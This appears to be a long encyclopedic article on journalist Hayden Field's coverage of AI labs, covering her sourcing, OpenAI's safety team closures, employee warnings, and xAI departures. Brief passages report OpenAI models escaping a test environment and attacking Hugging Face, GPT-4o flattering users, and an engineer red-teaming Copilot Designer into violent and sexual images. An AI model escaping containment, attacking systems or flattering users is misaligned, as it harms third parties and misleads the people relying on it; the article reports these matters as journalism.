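# Hayden Field's reporting on the AI industry: recurring themes, critical stance and influence

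## Field's career and how she gets her stories

Hayden Field is a journalist who covers the artificial intelligence industry. She reported on it for the American business news network CNBC from April 2023 and has been senior AI reporter at the technology news site The Verge since June 2025. She mainly covers frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. She has reported on labs that broke up or reorganised a safety team (a group that works to find, measure or reduce the risks of a lab's models), on employees who warned about their employer's products, and on OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Labs seldom volunteer information on such matters, so much of this reporting depends on what insiders told or showed her. The reliability of each story depends on the kind of evidence she had for it.

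### From Protocol to The Verge

Field comes from Atlanta and studied journalism and theatre at the University of Georgia. Her early jobs had little to do with AI. *CNBC hires Field to cover tech* (Roush, 2023) lists her work as travel editor at The Daily Meal, as a reporter for the personal finance journalist Jean Chatzky, and as associate editor at Entrepreneur. A National Press Foundation fellowship in AI reporting steered her towards the subject she later specialised in.

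She took up the AI beat at Protocol, a technology news site that started publishing in early 2020. Its executive editor promised coverage of "the people, power, and politics of tech" in a launch statement that Nieman Lab (2020) quoted. The pandemic soon put the site in trouble, and *Field among the 13 layoffs at Protocol* (Roush, 2020) reports that it laid off 13 people, including Field, on 21 April 2020. She then worked on contract for MIT Technology Review, according to her profile from that period on Authory, where journalists collect their articles. In August 2020 she joined Morning Brew, a publisher of business newsletters, and stayed until April 2023. The Org's *Hayden Field* describes that job as feature writing, interviews and moderating live events. Her newsletter there was Emerging Tech Brew, now Tech Brew.

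CNBC hired Field as a technology reporter, starting on 24 April 2023, almost five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her business coverage included the billions that Elon Musk's xAI hoped to raise for computing infrastructure, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies such as OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, and the brief removal of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. She also investigated OpenAI employees' concerns about donating their equity while the company's valuation soared, a story about both money and how much say a lab's employees have over something they nominally own.

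She started at The Verge on 2 June 2025. The Verge (2025) announced that she would lead its coverage of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Apple, and also report on how people use AI tools, how the tools are reshaping society and how regulators respond. This brief is wider than a business network's and includes daily news and long features. She has also guest-hosted *Decoder*, the interview podcast normally presented by the site's editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel.

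Field's Authory profile describes her as covering the tech industry's "shifting power dynamics" at Protocol, and two short staff biographies, HR Brew's *Hayden Field* and The Verge's *Hayden Field*, use nearly the same words. It is fair to take this as the subject she and her employers say she covers. Readers have to infer from her articles whether she is hostile to the labs or sympathetic to the people who leave them.

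### Professional standing

Other journalists and event organisers treat Field as an established specialist. SABEW, the American association of business journalists, listed her as a speaker for its 2026 conference and credited her with six years of covering AI, which places the start of that coverage at Protocol. She has moderated conversations at SXSW and CES, two large annual technology events, according to Harry Walker Agency's *Hayden Field*. The agency calls her "one of the leading journalists making sense of artificial intelligence" and promises audiences an independent view.

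The agency, however, is a speakers' bureau, and the page is an advertisement. Patel's praise in the hiring announcement calls for similar caution. He wrote that Field had "consistently delivered insightful coverage" and commended her "deep sourcing and sharp analysis". He was praising her work at CNBC, not his own site's output, but he was writing as her new employer on the day she started. A place on a conference programme is somewhat better evidence, since the organisers had other reporters to choose from, but it is still only evidence of reputation. None of these people judged whether she had got a particular story right, which an outside assessment of her reporting would have to do.

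### Unnamed staff

Field attributes the facts in her articles mainly to unnamed current or former staff, internal documents, public posts by departing employees, and the companies themselves. This grouping is based on a reading of her articles, not on her own account of her method.

An anonymous source is a person whose identity the reporter knows but does not publish. Employees of a lab may want anonymity because talking to a reporter could lose them their jobs or breach a confidentiality agreement, and those who have left may still hold shares whose value depends on the company. Field makes it easy for sources to contact her. She lists a contact for Signal, an encrypted messaging app, on her author page at The Verge, and in 2020 she was already using her Authory profile to tell sources to ask for one. Reporters on this subject commonly look for insiders. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who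 has investigated AI hiring tools, recommends doing so in advice published by the Reuters Institute, and says former employees of companies in the field were open to sharing what they knew.

In May 2024, an unnamed person told Field that OpenAI had disbanded its team on the long-term risks of AI. Wired had already published the news, so Field's report confirmed it through her own source. Such a confirmation is useful because it means a second newsroom has checked the story. It is less useful if both newsrooms spoke to the same person, which readers usually can't tell when both sources are anonymous.

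Insiders can establish some claims better than others. Someone who worked on a team knows whether it still exists and where its members went, but may have only a partial view of why management closed it, and may have left angry. A grievance does not make an account false, and is often why a person talks at all, but it can affect what they choose to tell. One or two people in a company of several thousand can describe what they saw, but not what its staff in general think. The same caution applies to Field's sources on OpenAI's Pentagon contract, where the dispute was partly over what the terms meant.

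### Documents and public posts

Documents avoid some of these difficulties. Later in May 2024 Field reported on an internal memo, viewed by CNBC, in which OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company. OpenAI had put the promise in writing, so nobody had to rely on a former employee's memory of it.

"Viewed by" means only that journalists at the outlet read the text. Readers can't tell from it whether the outlet kept a copy or what the unquoted parts contained. Whoever shared the memo also chose which one to share. A memo is good evidence of what managers told their staff on a certain day, but weaker evidence of what they did afterward. Court exhibits are easier to check because other people can read them too. Field's author page at The Verge also lists a story based on such exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in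 Musk v. Altman*, about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive.

Departing employees sometimes make a reporter's work easier by explaining publicly why they left. Jan Leike, who had co-led the disbanded OpenAI team, wrote on X that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and Field's coverage used his posts. Because such posts have a named author and fixed wording, the company can respond to him directly, and the reporter adds context and gets that response. But people who write these posts choose what to include and how to present themselves, and exit agreements may limit what they can say. Readers should also know that Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, later that month, though this does not discredit his criticism, which he had made at some personal sacrifice.

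### Company access and the Anthropic exclusive

Field also gets stories from the AI labs, which may grant interviews or give one outlet an exclusive. Her profile of a research team at Anthropic needed the company's cooperation, and in October 2026 she had the exclusive on a change to Anthropic's rules for its customers.

The change is short. Under a heading on cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists nine things that users of its model Claude must not do. Eight cover harms such as promoting self-harm, harassing individuals and glorifying violence. The ninth is "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic's staff enforce the policy through detection and monitoring, and penalties range from a warning to loss of access.

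Readers can confirm that this rule exists without relying on Field or any unnamed source, because Anthropic published the text and announced it on Thursday 8 October. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) covered the announcement the next day, including the limits the company had set. The ban covers only "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", and does not apply to ordinary frustration, pushback or dark themes in fiction. The exclusive therefore gave The Verge few facts that other newsrooms could not soon get for themselves.

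An exclusive like this is strong evidence of what a company has decided and how it wants to explain the decision, but it cannot establish that the explanation is complete. In the week of the announcement, nobody could know how often Anthropic would find a user in breach or how it would respond. Answering those questions requires other sources, perhaps users who have lost their accounts or staff who handle the cases.

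The arrangement also carries a risk that the other kinds of evidence do not. A reporter who hopes for another exclusive has a reason to be gentle with this one, and a company that picks the outlet and the timing can influence which part of a long document gets attention. In its usage policy, Anthropic also bans work on weapons and many forms of surveillance, and reserves the right to tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. Those terms make a less striking headline than the treatment of a chatbot, but they matter more to most people.

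None of this is evidence that Field softened her story, and the company's choice of outlet did not secure it a friendly reception elsewhere. Prada (2026), in *Anthropic Is Banning ‘Cruel’ Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot*, a column for Vice, credited The Verge with the news and then ridiculed the policy. He complained that technology companies neglect the women, LGBTQ+ people and racial minorities who face harassment on their platforms, while one of them protects "its investment, its cash cow". Prada offered no opinion on Field's reporting. When other outlets pick up a story, it can reach many more readers in a form its first reporter did not write. Prada, for example, described the rule's targets as people who hurl insults at Claude and left out the exemption for ordinary frustration that CBS News had reported that morning.

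### Checks on the evidence

The most useful standard way for reporters to make up for these weaknesses is to combine different kinds of evidence. A memo can confirm what a former employee remembers, and the former employee can explain what the memo was for and why the managers sent it when they did.

A second source helps if that person knows the facts independently, for example because both sources sat in the same meeting. If one of them only heard about the meeting from the other, the reporter still has a single witness, but an article that cites "two people familiar with the matter" looks the same in both cases. The reporter can ask each source how they know, but readers have to trust that she did unless the article explains how they know.

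As a last check, the reporter puts the claims to the company before publication and asks for comment. This gives the company a chance to correct mistakes, and its reply is often the only on-the-record statement in the piece. If the company denies a specific fact, later documents may contradict it, whereas a general statement that it takes safety seriously leaves the fact undisputed and commits it to no position. Silence is harder to interpret, because a company may decline to comment when the story is right or when its lawyers advise it never to discuss staff.

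## Coverage of AI labs' safety teams

In 2024 Field reported three times for CNBC that OpenAI had closed a safety team or moved its leader. Each time, another outlet or the departing leader had made the news public first. Her articles are therefore valuable for what she confirmed and how she connected the events.

### OpenAI's safety teams in 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, which would leave less for training and running products.

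Sutskever and Leike announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving, a day after OpenAI presented its new model GPT-4o. Wired reported on 17 May that the company had disbanded the team, and Field confirmed it the same day in CNBC's *OpenAI dissolves team focused on long-term AI risks*. She cited one anonymous source, who added that some members were moving to other teams. She drew on Leike's posts on X for the reasons. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, "until we finally reached a breaking point", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wanted OpenAI to become a "safety-first AGI company". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks.

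OpenAI had not yet commented to CNBC. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago". Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman then answered Leike on X, promising to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, took their post to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. If he is right, Leike and OpenAI's leaders disagreed about method as well as priorities, since Superalignment's job was to prepare for systems that did not exist yet.

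In July OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, head of its Preparedness team, to a job on AI reasoning. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause or contribute to catastrophes. Palazzolo broke the story in The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. In CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, Field credited that report and confirmed the move through unnamed sources. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would still work on safety in his new role.

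Accounts differ on whether this was a demotion. Field wrote that OpenAI had "removed" Madry, while a spokesperson said he would have a bigger role in the research organisation. Kaur and Biswas (2024) reported for Reuters that Altman called Madry's new project "very important" and said two other executives were taking over Preparedness as part of "unifying our safety work". Madry did not immediately respond to Reuters.

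Miles Brundage announced the end of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team on 23 October. His team had advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for increasingly powerful AI. Field reported the closure the next day in CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. She cited his reasons for leaving from the announcement: he thought his research would have more impact outside the company, he wanted to be less biased, and he had done what he set out to do at OpenAI. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision.

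In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage also wrote that the company's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", although he thought some limits were reasonable. Field left this out. She quoted his starkest sentence, that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", but not the qualification that followed, in which he said he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute the statement and distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He still recommended working at OpenAI to most people who could get a job there. His quarrel with the company, if he had one, was much milder than that of Leike, who had left in open conflict with it.

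### How background paragraphs make a pattern

Only the first seven of the October article's 31 paragraphs deal with Brundage and his team. The other 24 are background, and several repeat the July article almost word for word. Reporters often reuse paragraphs for readers who missed the earlier stories, but here the background also makes Brundage's resignation read as the latest in a series.

The word "another" in the headline presents the team's closure as one of a series. Field then recalls the end of Superalignment, OpenAI's possible conversion to a for-profit business, the resignation of three executives in September and a funding round that valued the company at $157 billion. She goes on to Madry's reassignment and an open letter from current and former employees, and ends with five paragraphs on Leike's criticism. Field links these events mostly by time. She writes that the team's closure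 "follows" the restructuring plans, and that Madry's move came "around the same time" as a letter in which Democratic senators asked about safety. She never writes that one event caused another. But a reader who finishes on Leike's complaints will probably assume that Brundage left for similar reasons, even though Brundage gave different ones.

Other writers made the connection openly. *End of an Era*, Obsolete's commentary on the same resignation, says it is "hard not to think" that the restructuring had something to do with the timing of Brundage's exit. Salib (2024) argued that the title of his piece, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, was the best explanation for Superalignment's closure. He rejected the alternative, that safety research had become obsolete and the team's leaders were clinging to their jobs, because both men could easily have moved to well-paid work on making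 AI more capable. Readers can examine Salib's argument for weak points, but Field's sequence is harder to dispute because each sentence in it is accurate and she leaves the inference to the reader.

Her choice of what to include still shapes that inference. "Safety team" covers groups with different jobs. Superalignment did technical research on future systems, while AGI Readiness was mainly a policy group that had included OpenAI's economic researchers until shortly before it closed. In the October background, Field also left out the company's explanation that it was integrating Superalignment's work with research, and instead quoted a vaguer line from Altman and Brockman about having "raised awareness" of AGI's risks and opportunities. But she included two details that a reporter who wanted only to damage the company would have cut. She reported that OpenAI had turned its Safety and Security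 Committee into an independent oversight committee of the board, and she repeated the company's assurance about Madry.

### Products before research

In May 2025, shortly before Field left for The Verge, she and her CNBC colleague Jonathan Vanian published *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. The headline states the theme, attributing it to experts, and echoes Leike's complaint of a year earlier. Field and Vanian spoke to more than a dozen people who work in AI, including some former employees of the companies concerned. Some asked not to be named because they weren't authorized to talk. The article covers Meta, Google and OpenAI, and its evidence differs by company.

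The reporters relied mostly on former employees for their account of Meta, who said the product group behind the Llama models had taken computing resources and staff from FAIR, the company's fundamental research unit. Meta replied that its commitment to FAIR "remains strong". Joelle Pineau, FAIR's departing head, said exploratory research still had strong support and that she was leaving for personal reasons. Even if the former employees are right, their account concerns research in general, including earlier work on drug therapies, so readers can learn little from it about safety.

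The reporting on Google is easier to check. The company released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's limits and how the developer tested them. CNBC asked about this on 2 April. Google published an incomplete card on 16 April and added its tests for dangerous capabilities on 28 April, more than a month after the release. Google had also written in a blog post that it tested its most advanced models for such capabilities "prior to their release", but later deleted those words. CNBC viewed a memo in which co-founder Sergey Brin told staff, "We can't keep building nanny products", and urged them to trust users more. Google said it had always been committed to developing AI responsibly.

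OpenAI tested o1 for dangerous capabilities on earlier versions than the one it released. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, told CNBC that those versions were nearly final and that the later changes were too small to matter, but conceded that the company could have explained this better. METR, an organisation that tests models for OpenAI, said it had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with their predecessors and could not see the newer models' internal reasoning. OpenAI responded that it had become more efficient at testing and assigned more people and infrastructure to it.

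The best evidence for this theme comes from OpenAI's own account and does not depend on anonymous sources. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o because users who tried it had liked it, even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. ChatGPT then flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted that releasing it had been "the wrong call".

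The article is less convincing where it treats research and safety as one thing. A company can neglect basic science and still test its products well. One of the experts, James White of CalypsoAI, said newer models were easier to trick into harmful answers. His firm sells security audits of such models, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

### Does reorganising weaken safety work?

Kahn's reporting in Fortune supports the claim that OpenAI deprived Superalignment of resources more strongly than Field's own 2024 articles do. Four days after her first report, he published accounts from half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to the promised computing power and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to him. His sources were anonymous and some may have shared Leike's grievance, but their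 accounts differed. Five said the shortage grew worse after the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one disagreed and said the problem had existed from the start.

The promise was vague. OpenAI had offered 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", meaning by July 2023, which is less than 20% of everything it would later acquire. CNBC's shorter wording omits this distinction. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the team would get equal yearly portions or most of its share in the fourth year. When OpenAI closed the team, it could therefore have argued that it still had time to deliver.

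Staff numbers are consistent with this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained that August. This is one former employee's count, and it means that slightly less than half had left, but by October Obsolete was citing it as "more than half".

A company can close a safety team without weakening its work. Colleagues can file warnings with a central safety group and then forget them, and the group's members may know less about a model than the engineers who build it. OpenAI made a similar case in July 2026, when it merged safety and research under one vice president and Heidecke left. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* quotes the company's promise to give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. If they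 get that role, the merger could do more for safety than a separate team that other managers ignore.

The fate of Brundage's projects is a reason to doubt promises that work will continue in another team. Some of the projects were to go to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, but OpenAI closed that team too, less than a year and a half after announcing it, and moved its seven members elsewhere. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported this, and the company confirmed it to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*.

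In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," in an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson added that the leaders for each area reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added the update.

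Both accounts have specialists in different areas taking responsibility for different risks, but they disagree about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. The practical question is whether anyone sees all the risks together and can stop a release. Jain may be that person, but a reporting line alone doesn't establish how much power she has. That summer, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, and it said it had paused training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. A company that cared only about products would probably not have done this voluntarily. But the pause came after a very public attack, and OpenAI has not said who decided to slow the work.

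In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three had accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety.

### Safety work inside and outside the labs

Field also wrote about safety researchers still working at AI labs. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), published in The Verge on 2 December 2025, profiled Anthropic's societal impacts team, which had nine members in a company of more than 2,000. Deep Ganguli, who leads the team, described its task as finding "inconvenient truths" about AI and publishing them. Its main tool, Clio, groups users' conversations by topic so that researchers can see what people do with Claude without reading individual chats. Using Clio, the team found people generating pornographic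 stories, and a network of bots producing spam that Anthropic's safety filters had missed. The team published these failures, and Anthropic improved its detection.

Field's sources for this article were named and spoke with Anthropic's permission, unlike her usual sources on OpenAI. She told readers that public relations staff stayed with her throughout her time in the building, and that Anthropic would not let her see the team's desks or give her a photograph of them. Ganguli said that in four years he had never felt unsupported by the company's leaders. His colleagues complained mildly that they had too little time, and said they wanted Anthropic to use their findings more in its products. They also admitted that Clio cannot track what people do after a conversation ends. Nobody in the article criticises the leadership, which may reflect a contented team or the conditions of the interviews.

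Field herself wrote that the team's freedom "may not last forever" and that many technology companies like transparency "until it's bad for business". *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*, an episode of The Verge's *Decoder* that week, discussed the same worry. In the introduction, the host compared the team with the content moderation groups that social media companies had built up and later cut. Anthropic still listed the team on its research pages in May 2026, but it is harder to know from outside whether the team was still free to embarrass the company.

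In September 2026 Field turned to researchers outside the companies in The Verge's *Inside the suddenly explosive world of AI safety*, whose summary line is "Researchers warned AI would go rogue. This is only the beginning." The article's web address includes the names METR and Redwood alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Redwood Research, like METR, is a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Unlike Ganguli's team, outside researchers don't need a lab's approval to publish, but they often need its permission to test a model properly. METR's complaints about o3 in Field's CNBC article are an example. Ganguli said access to usage data was one of his reasons for working at Anthropic, and researchers who leave a lab usually lose that access.

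### Does fear of AI serve the industry?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects to the whole genre of stories about AI catastrophe. He wrote it in October 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Ball argues that the industry itself imposed this story on the public. A warning that AI is dangerous because it is so brilliant flatters the people who make it, and journalists who assume that those people know best let them set the terms of the debate. Ball did not discuss Field, but his objection applies to much of her reporting, because her sources are often people who build AI or used to. Brundage knew of this problem and looked forward to his independence partly because people dismiss urgent claims from industry "as hype".

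Salib had answered a version of this argument in 2024. He wrote that companies do not normally advertise by telling customers that a product might kill them and their families, and that makers of cigarettes and opioids did the opposite. The warnings also do not always suit the employer, and statements by two Anthropic employees are difficult to see as marketing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe, as Fortune (2026) reported. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said companies build the technology anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

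This answers the charge of cynicism better than it answers Ball's view that the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth. Resigning from a well-paid job is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. A better defence of Field is that most of her findings don't depend on any forecast of extinction. Someone who dismisses such forecasts can still object that Google released a model without its safety documentation, or that OpenAI broke a promise to its own researchers. Some security experts similarly told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the escapes and attacks already recorded in 2026 call for tighter oversight, not panic.

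Ball's criticism applies more to her headlines than to her reporting. The nine people in "It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything" mostly study how people use a chatbot and how that affects their work, votes and feelings.

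## Employees' warnings and harm to users

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, and until May 2024 people who left could lose it by criticising the company. Equity vests once an employee has worked long enough to own it, so the company was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned. Kelsey Piper of Vox exposed the arrangement on 17 May 2024, the day Jan Leike explained his resignation on X. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement with no end date. Piper wrote, in a passage reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, that merely admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity "likely worth millions of dollars".

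Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later counted departures from OpenAI's safety staff, did refuse to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. A day after Piper's article, Sam Altman confirmed that the contract existed. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company papers that gave OpenAI the power to do so, some of them signed by Altman, which made his claim not to have known harder to believe.

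On 23 May, Field reported for CNBC on the memo in which OpenAI backed down. Quartz correctly credited Vox with the leaked documents and CNBC with the memo. Bloomberg also had the memo, and its *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the central promise, that the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", in the same words as CNBC. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees from the clauses. The exceptions were people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

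The memo removed the threat to cancel equity, but equity in a private company is of limited use to someone who can't sell it. OpenAI decided when staff could sell and had set a lower limit on how much former employees could sell than current ones. Field reported in June that the company would now give both groups the same limit. Former employees also still had to keep OpenAI's information confidential, and it is hard to give a convincing warning about a model without using any of that information.

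On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them did not give their names. They argued that whistleblower laws were not enough, because these mostly cover illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments: not to use contracts to stop criticism about risks; to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation; to let staff discuss risks openly as long as trade secrets stayed protected; and not to punish anyone who made confidential information about risks public after the other channels had failed.

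The last request was the most ambitious because it would let employees decide when internal channels had failed. OpenAI told CNBC that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. A hotline meets part of the second request, but the reports still go to the company that the employee is worried about.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Three months before that letter, on 6 March 2024, CNBC published Field's story about Shane Jones, an engineer who had first raised his concerns inside the company. Jones had worked at Microsoft for six years. He did not work on Copilot Designer, its image generator, but he was red-teaming it in his free time, which means trying to make a product fail or produce harmful output. OODA Loop's *Microsoft engineer warns company’s AI tool creates violent, sexual images, ignores copyrights* reproduces Field's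 opening, in which Jones sits at his computer late one December night and feels sickened by the images the tool has generated.

Jones reported his findings to Microsoft that month. The company would not withdraw the product and, Fortune (2024) reported, referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model generated the images. He told CNBC that OpenAI did not answer. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model, and deleted it when Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In January he wrote to US senators. He told Field that the response was slow because the Copilot team received more than 1,000 feedback messages a day and had only enough staff to deal with the worst problems.

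On the day Field's article appeared, Jones sent letters to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and to Microsoft's board. CNBC saw both letters, according to the summary *Microsoft AI engineer says Copilot Designer creates disturbing images*, and Jones posted the one to Khan on LinkedIn. He wanted Microsoft to take the tool off the market until it had better safeguards, or at least to warn users and stop rating the Android app as suitable for everyone. His main complaint was that harmless requests could produce harmful pictures. WHDH, a Boston television station, quotes him as writing that the tool, given only the words "car accident", tended to add "an inappropriate, sexually objectified image of a woman".

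CNBC could test the claim in this story, unlike those in Field's reporting on OpenAI. Its journalists typed in the prompts themselves and got the same kinds of image. Nover lists them in *Troubling images plague Microsoft’s Copilot*: demons alongside terms from the abortion debate, teenagers with assault rifles, sexualised women in violent scenes, and underage drinking and drug use. The tool also drew Disney characters, which may have breached copyright.

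After CNBC reproduced the results, readers no longer had to rely on Jones's word for what Copilot Designer could make. But an image generator gives a different picture each time, so reproducing a harmful result shows that it is possible but doesn't establish how common it is. CNBC could not test Jones's account of how Microsoft had treated him, and his letters are not independent evidence of it because he wrote them.

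Microsoft did not dispute the images. It replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and encouraged them to use its "robust internal reporting channels", which Jones had used for three months.

Microsoft quickly changed the product. *Microsoft accused of selling AI tool that spews violent, sexual images*, a report on the CNBC story, found the tool "heavily filtering outputs" after Jones's warning. On 8 March Field reported that Microsoft had blocked three terms from her first article, "pro choice", the misspelling "pro choce" and "four twenty", as well as "pro life". The tool now refused to draw children playing assassins with rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Microsoft said it was continuously adjusting its filters.

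The prompt "car accident" still gave CNBC images of pools of blood and mutated faces, and "automobile accident" returned women in revealing clothes on top of wrecked cars. Disney characters also still appeared. Microsoft had therefore blocked certain words in prompts but left the more serious defect in place, since a prompt filter does little to stop harmful images that come from innocent prompts.

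Jones's letters and Field's article came out on the same day, so timing alone can't separate their effects. The blocked words suggest that Microsoft was working from the article, because they included "pro choce", which appeared there and which Jones's reports gave Microsoft little reason to single out. Two days later, Microsoft had still not fixed the main example in Jones's letter to Khan. The article probably determined which prompts Microsoft dealt with first. But Microsoft may already have been preparing stronger filters because of Jones's earlier reports, and the letters may have led to changes that nobody outside could see. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but said nothing more. Field would also have had no story without Jones, who spent months finding prompts that her colleagues could check in a week.

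### Departures from xAI

Almost two years later, Field wrote about Elon Musk's xAI, where former staff said nobody was checking at all. In February 2026, co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced that they were leaving, along with several engineers. Six of the twelve original founders remained. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had just agreed to merge with xAI, and he described some of the departures as part of a reorganisation.

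Field (2026) reported another explanation from two anonymous former employees in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, published by The Verge on 13 February. The first, who had left earlier that year and feared retaliation, said many colleagues were disillusioned by the company's interest in sexual content and its disregard for safety. He said Grok, xAI's chatbot, had turned towards such content partly because the company had let its safety team go, leaving little review of the models beyond basic filters for things like child sexual abuse material. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. Field found no safety team on the new organisation chart that Musk had posted on X.

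The second source went further, telling her, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." He said engineers released their work immediately, for a long time without any human review, and that Musk was deliberately making the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. His claim of "zero safety" doesn't quite fit the first source's account, in which some filters survived. Both men also complained that xAI was only copying what its competitors had already done. That disappointment could have affected how they saw everything else, but it hardly gives them a motive to invent the loss of a safety team.

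Their accounts mattered because users had recently flooded X with sexualised pictures of real people, which Grok had made without those people's consent. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* put the total at more than one million images, including some of minors. PBS reported that Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over explicit fakes of herself. In January xAI said it had disabled Grok's ability to make sexualised images of real people.

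Field told readers that others had already reported the weakness of xAI's safety work. Earlier that month, the Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* had drawn on documents as well as unnamed insiders. Two insiders said the safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Safety staff at X had also repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. If the Post is right, the team was already tiny before Field's first source saw it disappear.

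Musk answered on X within two days, replying to Zvi Mowshowitz, who had posted quotations from Field's article and who wrote a long commentary on the affair, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk wrote that "everyone's job is safety" and that this was better than "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He claimed that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either and made the safest car and the safest rocket.

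Musk's reply supports the main point of Field's report, because he defended the absence of a safety department instead of denying it. He did not address the claim that engineers released models without review. Mowshowitz objected that Tesla and SpaceX both have dedicated safety teams, and that making safety everyone's job is no reason to have no specialists. He also asked whether xAI's earlier safety department had been fake. Musk's general point is not absurd, since a small team that nobody listens to can give false reassurance, but it would have been more persuasive if he had explained who at xAI could stop a release.

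In June 2026 Devin Kim, an early member of the team that refined Grok after its initial training, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court, claiming that they had fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. Kim says he found that Grok favoured some racial groups over others, and he worried that it could help users make bombs or biological weapons, according to *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (Mekelburg and Arroyo, 2026). He says the company dismissed him just before he was due to present his findings to its leaders.

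These are allegations, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to them. Kim also had reasons to want attention. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that he sued three days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public, and a week after the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit focused on AI's dangers, announced him as its president. His farewell post on X the previous October had opened cheerfully with his work on research tools. But people often leave politely, and a named plaintiff, unlike an anonymous source, can be questioned under oath.

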